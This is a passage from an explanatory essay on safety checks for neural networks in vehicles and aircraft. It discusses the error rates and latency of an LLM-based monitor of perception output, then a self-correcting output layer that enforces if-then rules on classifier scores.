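| | Monitor accepted | Monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lists | 57 | 633 |
| Wrong lists | 5 | 305 |

The monitor missed only 1.6% of the wrong lists, but it also rejected 92% of the correct ones, and a monitor that rejected everything would miss none. Its decisions do provide some information, since 31% of all lists were wrong, compared with 8% of those it accepted. But a car can't operate with a camera whose output it ignores 94% of the time. The models also took about six seconds per response, and a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time.

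Even the 1.6% is doubtful. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues count 69% of LLaVA's lists as correct in the table, but elsewhere in the paper they report that only 7.8% matched the photographs exactly. The two counts must use different definitions of a mistake, and by the stricter one the monitor may have missed more.

### Correcting the output

A system can also enforce a rule on its own output. In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) add a final layer to a classifier that checks rules of the form

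if P(x), then Q

where P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the order of the scores. One example is the rule from the first section about when an aircraft must not get the advice "clear of conflict". If the scores break a rule, the layer reorders them so that they obey it, and keeps the original answer at the top whenever the rules allow this. If no order satisfies all the rules, it gives no answer.

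The rules then hold for every input to a network of any size, and no verifier is needed. In experiments by Leino and colleagues, the extra layer took 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds, regardless of network size. An answer can obey the rules and still be wrong. The aircraft rule, for example, excludes one of the five possible pieces of advice, and the network still selects among the other four.

For trucks, the obstacle is again P, because a program must be able to decide whether P holds for each input. But a program can decide whether the second network g detects a truck. With that rule, if "car" has the highest score and g detects a truck, the layer could move "truck" above "car".

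A correcting layer is a problem for the third view because it makes specifications like those of Xie and colleagues true by construction, even for networks that no verifier can handle. Its one drawback compared with a proof is that the vehicle has to run g on every image.
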